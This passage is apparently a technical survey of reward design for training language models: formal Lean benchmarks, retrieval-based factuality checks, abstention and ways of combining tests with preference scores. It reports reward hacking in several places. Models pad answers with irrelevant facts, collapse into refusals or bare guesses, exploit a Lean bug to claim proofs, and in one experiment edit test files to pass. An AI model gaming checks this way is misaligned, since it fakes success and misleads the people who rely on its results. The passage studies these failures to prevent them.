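Such mistakes also affect research problems. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic, produced a valid but trivial proof for Problem 124 in a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended. In Problem 480, the formal translation required m rather than n to be nonzero.

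To verify an ordinary written proof, a mathematician must follow every step. If the proof has been formalised and Lean has accepted it, the mathematician can concentrate on the statement and the definitions it uses. That is usually far less to read, but a single wrong symbol in either can make the proof irrelevant.

### The audit of five formal benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements by writing programs that search for common hazards, such as subtraction that might be cut off at zero or division by a quantity that might be zero (in Lean, dividing by zero gives zero). They ran the programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 findings.

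This doesn't mean that nearly half of the problems are wrong, because several versions contain the same problems, one problem can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are false alarms. On the ProverBench benchmark, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the warnings. Only 398 findings came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample. Half of these, 199, were uses of unproved assumptions in ProverBench.

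Faulty statements can make scores too high or too low. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects and tested two models trained through reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs.

| Model | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion parameters | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

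The original statements were impossible to prove, so the zeros don't measure the models' ability. Many statements in another benchmark were too weak, and correcting them lowered the models' scores. In training, an impossible statement wastes computing power because every attempt gets zero. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because the model earns a reward for proving the wrong thing.

### Using Lean as a reward

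DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also benefited from a bug in Lean. In versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could appear to succeed even though the kernel had not checked a complete proof. At least three of the model's claimed proofs depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but a policy that receives millions of rewards may well come across another bug like it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a current version of Lean, recording which version the statements were written for and listing the axioms behind every accepted proof. The list would reveal, for example, a proof that relies on `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished proof. If an unsolved problem ends in `sorry`, Lean treats the problem as proved, and a model could cite it instead of proving it. They also recommend banning `native_decide`, a command that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel. A separate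 tool, comparator, rejects such commands and accepts only a conservative set of axioms.

These precautions protect the proof check but not the translation of answers into Lean. Gupta and Joshi report that a system that automatically translated answers into Lean before proving them had a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Simple answer matching did better in Huang and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different data. Proofs are therefore most useful where no answer key exists, for example to check an answer chosen by majority vote.

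Language models can help find bad translations, but people have to review the results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a reviewer would read about four warnings for each real error. The designer can reduce this work by first having a prover attempt both the statement and its negation. If the negation has a proof, the statement is false as written. A very short proof of a supposedly hard problem is also a good reason to reread the statement.

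## Check claims against retrieved documents

Retrieved documents may confirm or rule out the claims in a biography or an explanation of how vaccines work, even though such texts have no single right answer and can't be turned into formal proofs. The checkers described here score each response by itself, unlike a judge that uses web search to choose between two responses.

### Scoring claims or whole responses

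VeriScore, a widely used method, scores a response claim by claim:

1. A language model splits the response into separate claims that someone could verify.
2. A search engine retrieves pages for each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the pages support the claim.

The score is the share of claims that the retrieved pages support. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a slightly different version, F / (T + 1), as a training reward, where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims.

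In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler check called binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). It retrieves passages for the whole response, and a language model, the verifier, reads them together with the response. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model writes about an invented scientist: "Mara Lind was a botanist. She was born in Uppsala in 1902, described three species of moss and played the cello." This contains five claims. A search finds an obituary that confirms her profession, birthplace and the three species of moss. The obituary gives her birth year as 1904 and doesn't mention music.

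| Response | Supported claims | Share supported | F / (T + 1) | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Year corrected | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.67 | 1 |
| Year corrected, cello removed | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.80 | 1 |
| The same, plus ten true facts about moss | 14 of 14 | 100% | 0.93 | 1 |
| "Mara Lind was a botanist." | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know who she was." | 0 of 0 | undefined | 0 | 1 |

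Each score has a flaw that could skew training. The plain share scores the one-sentence answer as high as the full biography. Adding 1 to the denominator fixes this, but then the ten irrelevant facts about moss get the highest score. Binary RAR gives a refusal full reward and doesn't penalize the claim about the cello, which the model may have made up.

### Training with the binary reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and kept only prompts whose answers contained facts that a search could check. Before training, they saved up to ten web pages for each prompt and dropped prompts for which they found fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages, and Qwen3-32B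 checked each response against them. Because it processed each response only once, it checked two to four times as many responses as VeriScore in the same time.

They compared the result with four other ways of training the same models. Supervised fine-tuning used the most factual of eight responses to each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, used pairs that differed in factuality but had similar lengths. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward and the other with VeriScore.

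For long answers, the hallucination rate in the table is the share of claims that retrieved text didn't support. For short answers, it is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it was free to say "I don't know".

| Training | 8B, long answers | 8B, short answers | 4B, long answers | 4B, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
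| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

In the paper, the 8B model's long answers had a starting rate of 76.2% on a set of biographies and 47.6% on a second benchmark, WildHallucinations, for an average of 61.9%. Binary RAR reduced the biography rate to 45.8% and the average to 37.5%. The 39.3% reduction in the paper's summary is the relative drop in the average. The summary also reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers on two sets of short questions, PopQA and GPQA, but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions were 62% and 43%.

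Training shortened the 8B model's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average. It mostly removed false claims, since the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

Binary RAR also largely preserved general ability. Across ten benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, the 8B model's average went from 61.6 to 62.2 and the 4B model's from 58.7 to 58.2. With the VeriScore reward, the 8B model's average fell to 59.6. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two responses is better, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore and to 53.9 with binary RAR.

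Chen, Asai and colleagues also used these benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so the benchmarks aren't an independent test of side effects. They stopped if a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) lost more than 10% on any benchmark, which would tend to keep large losses out of the results. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score is about 23% below the starting score, so it's unclear whether they applied the same rule to that model.

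The penalty for drifting from the starting model is also essential, because a model could earn the maximum reward by always refusing. In one test, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers with a penalty weight of 0.001, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this. The main experiments used 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model, so designers will likely need to tune the weight for each model.

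To find out which part of the reward mattered, Chen, Asai and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Turning VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a threshold of 50% still lowered response quality. So did rewarding the share of claims that no document contradicted, because the model added true statements of little relevance. When the verifier rated the whole response from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in a style the verifier rated highly. Only an all-or-nothing reward based on a single verdict on the whole response avoided these problems.

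### Guarding a continuous reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran into similar problems with claim-level rewards. In an early experiment, a model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Their full reward for a response is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

where W is 1 if a language model prefers the response to the starting model's own answer, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before. A response in the wrong format gets −1. An empty answer therefore earns nothing from the first two terms, and a list of irrelevant facts should lose the comparison.

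They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response over the starting model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
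| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| With both (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| With both (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version whose results looked most factual was also the one GPT-4o rated lowest. The comparison with the starting model's answer was the most important safeguard, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model. Not all of its gain came from the reward, because they had first fine-tuned the model on responses selected by VeriScore. This step alone raised the supported share to 55.9%.

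A missing relevance term may also explain part of VeriScore's poor AlpacaEval result in the binary RAR study. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain how they calculated that baseline's claim score but don't mention a relevance term. If they left it out, they compared binary RAR with a version of the continuous reward that was already known to lower response quality.

Claim-level scoring takes a lot of computation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that VeriScore uses about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced the time per response from two minutes to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but verification alone required 32 high-end graphics processors.

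### Attempts to repeat the results

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained five models with both rewards as baselines for their own method. Their score combines the supported share with recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 1. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Continuous reward | Binary RAR |
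|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards helped the Llama models but did almost nothing for the two Qwen models that Chen, Asai and colleagues had used. On biographies, the supported share for Qwen3-4B fell from 26% to 23% after training with binary RAR, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from 18% to 54%. The choice of score doesn't explain the difference, but the two teams also used different training prompts and different models to grade the answers. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a baseline, so the rerun doesn't refute the original result, though it suggests that the large gains depend on details of the setup.

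In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, including the continuous reward but not binary RAR. They trained the same Llama model with each method and scored the results the same way, and none gave a substantial improvement. With the continuous reward, the share of claims in biographies that were supported rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. However, this run used only about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward hardly rose either, so the run can't show what full training would achieve.

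They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of that model's biographies and showed that such claims increased its reward. But the other models that wrote at length included such claims in up to 46% of biographies, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward caused that model to include them.

### Contradicted, unsupported and not found

The two designs differ most on claims that no document confirms. Such a claim is contradicted if a retrieved document conflicts with it, unsupported if the documents cover its subject but neither confirm nor contradict it, and not found if the search returned nothing relevant.

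| Status of the claim | Example | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Lind was a botanist, and the obituary agrees | Counts as right | No effect |
| Contradicted | Born in 1902, but the obituary gives 1904 | Counts as wrong | Whole response gets 0 |
| Unsupported | Played the cello, which the obituary doesn't mention | Counts as wrong | No effect |
| Not found | Any claim about Lind if the search misses the obituary | Counts as wrong | No effect |

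If the search misses the obituary, VeriScore gives the original biography 0 out of 5, although three of its claims are right. Binary RAR gives it full reward despite the wrong year. VeriScore therefore discourages true claims that are hard to verify, while binary RAR doesn't penalize invented details that no document mentions. Chen, Asai and colleagues evaluated long answers more strictly than their training reward did, counting only supported claims as correct. The hallucination rate still fell, so at least in their experiment, the model didn't replace its false claims with unverifiable ones.

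In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an all-or-nothing reward that also gives 0 for any unsupported sentence. A language model judged each sentence against a supplied document or, if there was none, against general knowledge. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with no unsupported or contradicted sentences rose from 21% to 41%. But the average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and the answers covered less of what the questions required. The model's win rate in creative writing, which the training didn't include, fell from 21% to 11%. A second model showed the same pattern, and its average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

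A reward can also treat wrong content differently from missing content. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared two ways of scoring medical answers against a list of criteria. One marked each criterion pass or fail, and the other gave negative credit for incorrect content. With pass/fail scoring, the model earned more reward in training but did worse on medical benchmarks (49.3 against 51.5). A longer answer could collect more credit under pass/fail scoring even if some of the added material was wrong.

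### What the documents add

A retrieval check can only catch an error if the search finds a document about it. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their pages by searching for an OpenAI model's answer already stored in WildChat, so the pages probably cover the facts in that answer better than other facts the trained model might mention. To measure coverage, a designer can plant errors in correct responses, as in the tests of human labelers, and count how often the search returns a passage that contradicts them.

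The choice of source can change the result more than the training does. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed. Passages from the articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A wider search covers more claims but also brings in less reliable pages, so the designer should record which page each verdict relied on and check a sample of those pages.

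Sources also need to be independent of one another. Suppose a yes-or-no claim is as likely to be true as false before checking, and each page is right about it 90% of the time. If three independent pages agree, the probability that they are right is 99.9% (the odds are 9³ = 729 to 1). If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 90%, so the checker should count copies as one source.

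It also matters that the retrieved documents are independent of the model's training text. A model may have learned a false claim from the same page the checker retrieves, and the check would then repeat the error. A page from the training data can still be useful, because models don't retain everything in their training data. The people in the biography benchmark come from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in Qwen3's training data, yet three-quarters of the 8B model's claims about them were unsupported.

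The verifier then has to read the documents correctly. Amatya and colleagues labeled 300 claims by hand and compared their verdicts with VeriScore's. Where the two annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. If these rates held for all the biographies and VeriScore accepted 35% of the claims, about 57% would actually have support (0.97 × 35% + 0.35 × 65%). *FARCA* (2026) proposes giving less weight to less reliable verdicts. It also points out that a single score for a response with true and false claims spreads the credit or blame over all of them, so a false claim can make the wording of a nearby true claim less likely.

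Training on feedback from retrieved documents improved the 8B model's judgment about when to answer, but didn't teach it many new facts. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made it answer every PopQA question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

### Claims that documents can't settle

Some questions have no agreed answer. If some historians estimate that 8,000 soldiers died in a battle and others estimate 12,000, VeriScore may accept either number because some page supports it. A verifier that checks for contradictions may reject both because some page contradicts each one. A response that gives the range and names the sources can pass either check, so the designer should decide in advance that the intended answer to such questions is one that describes the disagreement.

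A mistake can look well established when many sources copy it. If newspapers repeat an encyclopedia's wrong date, the correct date from an archive will appear to contradict most of the evidence. More searches won't help unless they lead to the original record.

Saved pages also become outdated. If a company replaces its chief executive after the designer saves the pages, the checker rewards the old name and penalizes the new one. The designer can store the date of each page, put a date in the question ("Who led the company in March 2025?") and leave out prompts about very recent events.

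Other claims may be true although nobody has written them down, such as what a village baker charged for bread in a particular week or a new conclusion the model has drawn from known facts. VeriScore treats these as errors, and binary RAR accepts them without evidence. Neither reward measures whether they are right, so the designer should exclude prompts that mainly call for such claims or check the claims another way.

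### When the model declines to answer

After training with binary RAR, the 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. The published percentages imply the following changes per 1,000 questions:

| Benchmark | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 204 → 180 | 712 → 268 | 84 → 552 |
| GPQA | 488 → 442 | 500 → 283 | 12 → 275 |

On PopQA, the model gave 444 fewer wrong answers and 24 fewer right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 5% as much harm as a right one does good. On GPQA, where the model was more accurate, the threshold is 21%.

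Luo and colleagues give the general rule. If a right claim is worth u₁ and a wrong one costs u₂, the model should make the claim only if its probability of being right is at least

u₂ / (u₁ + u₂).

If a wrong claim does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 75% sure.

A fixed reward for declining may not produce this behavior. *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers stopped the model from declining at all, while a fixed reward for declining led to an "abstention trap". GRPO's scaling helps explain the trap. Suppose a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns 0.1, and in eight attempts at a hard question the model answers wrongly six times and declines twice. Each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if declining earned 0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Hard questions therefore push the model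 strongly towards declining, and the habit can spread to questions it could have answered.

Amatya and colleagues saw this collapse in KnowRL, a method for short questions that gives +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In four of their training runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the time. A run with the published learning rate and initial fine-tuning didn't collapse.

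Several newer methods vary the reward for declining to answer by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) first estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly, then bases the reward for declining on one minus that chance. *CalibraRL* (2026) estimates the chance during training from the other answers sampled for the same question. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards declining only on questions that have no answer, and also scores the explanation that follows.

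A single accuracy figure can hide a loss of usefulness. The released KnowRL model scored 5.7% on 500 questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, up from 2.0%, but the score left out questions that the model declined. It declined 93% of the 500, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Declining may well be sensible on questions this hard, but the higher score didn't mean that the model knew more. The designer should report right, wrong and declined answers separately, and repeat the test without allowing the model to decline. It also helps to include questions that the model reliably answered before training, since any refusal there is a clear loss.

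Long answers require a different measure, because a model can leave out facts without openly declining. Counting supported claims helps, but irrelevant claims inflate the count. The recall figure that Luo and colleagues use also depends on which models are compared, because the expected number of claims is the median across those models. Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models could shift the combined score for identical responses by more than 0.1.

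Wang and colleagues instead list the points that a good answer to each question should cover. Required points make up 80% of the score, and optional ones count only after the answer covers all the required ones. If a biography of Lind must give her profession, her dates and her main work, "Mara Lind was a botanist" covers one of the three required points and scores 0.27. In training, they combined this coverage score, weighted 0.4, with full support, weighted 0.5, and a comparison with the starting model's answer, weighted 0.1. Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 27%, and its coverage rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The strict reward increased the share of fully supported answers more, but coverage fell to 0.33.

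## Combine a checker with human and model judgement

A designer who wants programs that are both correct and readable has to combine test results with a score based on human preferences. Tests can show that a program works, but they don't measure readability, which the preference score can cover. That score isn't enough by itself because it may favor a program that crashes. Even if both signals are sound, a poor rule for combining them can ruin training.

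### Four rules for one pair of programs

Suppose a model writes two programs that sort invoices by date. Program A passes every test, but it is one long function with variables named x1 to x9. Program B is short and well commented, but it crashes on an empty list and fails the suite. A reward model trained on human preferences scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results. A gate uses preference only to compare programs that pass the tests. Routing chooses the signal by type of task, for example tests for code and human preference for a birthday poem. The last option is to base the final judgement on a person or language model that has seen the test results.

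| Rule | Program A (correct, ugly) | Program B (wrong, elegant) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 50% on tests | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Weighted sum, 25% on tests | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Gate: test result × (1 + preference) / 2 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Routing: tests alone for code | 1 | 0 |
| Judge who sees the test results | Probably preferred | Probably rejected |

If w is the weight on the tests, the weighted sum ranks A first when

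w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.9(1 − w),

which requires w to be above 0.375. The threshold is different for every pair. If the preference scores have no upper limit, a large enough gap can outweigh the tests at any weight below 100%.

The gate gives B no reward, however elegant it is. A third program that is correct and has a preference score of 0.8 would get 0.90, so training still favors readable code among programs that work. Routing gives both that program and A a reward of 1, so training does not favor readable code.

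All of this assumes that the test suite catches the crash. If no test uses an empty list, B passes, and both the gate and the equal-weight sum give B 0.95 and A 0.65. A judge who reads the code might still notice the mistake.

### Weighted sums on fixed pairs

Rodriguez Dominguez tested weighted sums on existing pairs of outputs, without training a policy on the combined score. The measure was how often that score ranked the better output first. For GSM8K, each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution by the model Mistral-7B. The combined score was

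S = α × (human-preference score) + (1 − α) × (checker's verdict),

where the verdict is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

| Weight on the human-preference score (α) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (preference alone) | 0.696 |
| 0.75 | 0.868 |
| 0.5 | 0.983 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 |
| 0 (checker alone) | 1.000 |

The same answer key supplies the checker's verdict and determines which solution counts as correct, so the last figure has to be 1.000. The figures in between mostly depend on how large the preference score's mistakes were. At equal weights, the combined score is wrong only if the preference score favors the incorrect solution by at least 1, the gap between a pass and a fail, which happened in 1.7% of pairs. At α = 0.75, the preference score has to favor the incorrect solution by only one-third or more, which happened in 13.2% of pairs. The experiment doesn't show how much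 an imperfect checker would help.

In the experiments on real preference data, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 human comparisons and tested them on 300 more. The added signal was the likelihood that TinyLlama, a small language model, assigned to each answer, so these experiments didn't include an outside check.

| Reward model | Human preferences alone | Best mixture |
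|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.399 | 0.458 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.441 | 0.465 |

Every figure is below the 0.5 that guessing would score, and none of these results is evidence about checkers. Reversing all of BERT-tiny's verdicts would give 0.601, better than any mixture in the table. When 40% of the training labels were deliberately flipped, the BERT-tiny mixture scored 0.462, so the labels seem to have contributed very little. The paper also states that mixing matched or exceeded human-only accuracy at every training-set size, but its figures show the mixture behind in 4 of 12 comparisons, twice by only 0.001 or 0.002.

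### The HumanEval result

On HumanEval, each pair contained a program that passed its tests and one that failed. A reward model for style picked the correct program in 48.1% of pairs. Using the test result picked it in 100%, again because of how the pairs were built. Combining the two with equal weights gave 48.1%, the same as the reward model alone.

Before mixing, Rodriguez Dominguez standardized both signals by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. According to the paper, this step removed the variation in test results within each pair, so the style score determined the ranking. Rodriguez Dominguez calls this "batch" normalization but doesn't specify which scores formed a batch.

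One possible reconstruction is that each pair was standardized separately. Any two different scores then become +1 and −1, whatever their original size. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At equal weights this gives:

| Style score favors | Correct program's total | Wrong program's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct program | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 | Right |
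| The wrong program | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | Tie |

Whenever the tests and the style score disagree, the mixture produces a tie. If ties count as failures, the mixture is right exactly when the style score is right, which reproduces the 48.1% accuracy. Counting each tie as half a success would give 74%, and raising the weight on the tests to 51% would give 100%.

A weakness of this reconstruction is that it doesn't fit the control runs with random or shuffled signals, where accuracy again matched the style score. If the reconstruction were correct, a random signal would agree with a correct style verdict only half the time, and accuracy would fall to about 24%. The software may instead have standardized all the correct programs as one batch and all the wrong ones as another. Every test result would then be 1 in the first batch and 0 in the second, and software usually turns values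 with no spread into zeros. The test result would drop out completely, as the paper's explanation suggests, and random signals would leave accuracy close to chance.

In either case, the scaling step could make a perfect signal useless. A designer can catch this by calculating the combined reward by hand for a few pairs where the two signals disagree.

### Why a small weight doesn't protect correctness

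Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that when a problem is so hard that no program passes the tests, standardization erases the weight given to other rewards in training. Suppose correctness gets 90% of the weight and elegance 10%, and none of eight programs passes but two are elegant. Those two get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. As with the fixed reward for declining to answer, GRPO's scaling gives the elegant programs an advantage of +1.73, exactly what two passing programs would have had. A weight of 1% would give the same result.

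They also use a simplified choice between two ways of answering to show why an equal-weight sum fails even without this effect. Suppose a bare guess is always brief and is right 10% of the time. A worked solution is right and brief 10% of the time, right but long 81% of the time, and wrong and long the other 9%. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, a guess earns 1.10 points on average and a worked solution earns 1.01. The guess scores higher because it always earns the point for brevity, while a worked solution is sometimes wrong. Li and colleagues prove that, in this model, average GRPO updates lead the policy to guess all the time, even if it starts out mostly writing worked solutions.

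Their gate gives 0 to a wrong answer, 0.5 to a right but long answer, and 1 to a right and brief one. The guess then averages 0.10 and the worked solution 0.505, so training shifts the model towards worked solutions.

### Sums and gates compared in training

Li and colleagues then trained two Qwen3 models on difficult mathematics problems with both kinds of reward. An answer counted as brief if it had fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives pass@4 on new problems and the average answer length.

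| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | Tokens | 4 billion parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0% | 479 | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Sum, equal weights | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Sum, 90% on correctness | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Reward only if right and brief | 14.2% | 9 | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

With the sums, the models mostly stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess. The gate lowered scores by 3 to 5 points compared with rewarding correctness alone, but it shortened the answers by 33% and 44%.

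The row above the gate shows a rule that rewards only answers that are both right and brief. It failed as badly as the sums, even though it looks stricter than the gate. A correct but long solution earns nothing, the same as a wrong one, so the model has little to learn from until it happens to write a short correct answer. A gate should therefore always give some reward for correctness alone. In the running example, rewarding only the programs that both the labeler and the suite accept would leave 26.5% of the right programs without a reward.

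Results for code were similar. When programs also earned a reward for running in less than 60 milliseconds, the equal-weight sum reduced the larger model's pass@4 from 45.9% to 35.0%. The gate raised it to 59.5%, about the same as rewarding correctness alone (59.3%), and its programs ran slightly faster. In another test, Li and colleagues rewarded negative answers. With 90% of the weight on correctness, the sum left the larger model almost unharmed at 61.6% but reduced the smaller one to 4.0%. A weight that is safe for one model may therefore harm another.

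If it isn't obvious which signal deserves priority, they suggest briefly training a copy of the model on each signal alone and prioritizing the signal that changes the model least. This method picked correctness in all of their settings. They concede that a small change doesn't guarantee that a signal matches what the designer wants.

The second signals in these experiments were simple automatic rules that a model can satisfy without solving anything. A human-preference score is harder to satisfy perfectly, so the collapse might be slower or less complete. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using model, describes the same weakness in a weighted sum that also gave points for behavior such as grounding answers in tool results, which the model could earn even when its answer was wrong. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using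 preference rewards only for secondary goals and making them depend on successful execution where possible.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, found no well-documented study that used a reward model for readability in reinforcement learning and then measured readability independently. It also notes that a program can pass its tests by treating particular inputs as special cases, so a correctness gate alone doesn't ensure maintainable code.

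### When human examples guard the checker

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used examples of good work as the second signal. A discriminator model was trained to distinguish these examples from the policy's outputs. The reward was the test result multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the output was one of the examples. The discriminator kept learning as the policy trained, so the policy couldn't rely on a fixed set of tricks to fool it.

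For bug fixing, the examples were 22,000 programs that people had repaired. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as the human ones. A model trained on tests alone reached a similar accuracy but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Adding the two signals instead of multiplying them made little difference here.

The choice mattered much more in a number puzzle where the policy could pass by editing the test file. Suppose the discriminator gives a score of 0.5 to an honest attempt and 0.05 to an edited test file (these numbers are invented).

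| Output | Test result | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Edited test file | 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Cheating gets a much higher reward than an honest failure under the sum, but almost no reward under the product. In the experiment, the product raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% and kept cheating at about 1%. Every version trained on the flawed tests alone ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent this.

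If a group has no honest solution, GRPO's standardization would still magnify the 0.05, so the method probably depends on the model solving some of the problems honestly. The examples for this puzzle came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them contained the same cheating. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method always prevents this cheating.

The discriminator's input is another design choice. In a story-writing experiment, a discriminator given whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down. Training became more stable when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

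### When the checker rejects many right answers

A strict gate discards the second signal for every output the checker rejects, which is a real loss if many of those outputs are right. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared checkers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to grade automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model specialized in mathematics, with a low threshold, accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. The checker did better on the Youden index (0.68 against 0.45), but the reward model accepted many right answers that the checker rejected.

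Their method, HERO, keeps the reward model's scores within two narrow bands. For each problem, it rescales the scores of rejected answers to lie between −α and α, and those of accepted answers to lie between 1 − β and 1 + β. With α and β both at 0.05, the best rejected answer gets 0.05 and the worst accepted one gets 0.95. The reward model can change the order within each band but can't move a rejected answer above an accepted one.

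Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check, then on two whose answers are hard to check.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
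| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, although when trained on hard-to-check problems it was only 1.7 points ahead of the reward model on the first set of benchmarks. Part of its gain came from giving more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores varied widely. The scores of rejected answers mattered more than those of accepted ones. Giving graded scores only to rejected answers raised accuracy on hard-to-check problems from 62.2% to 68.4%.

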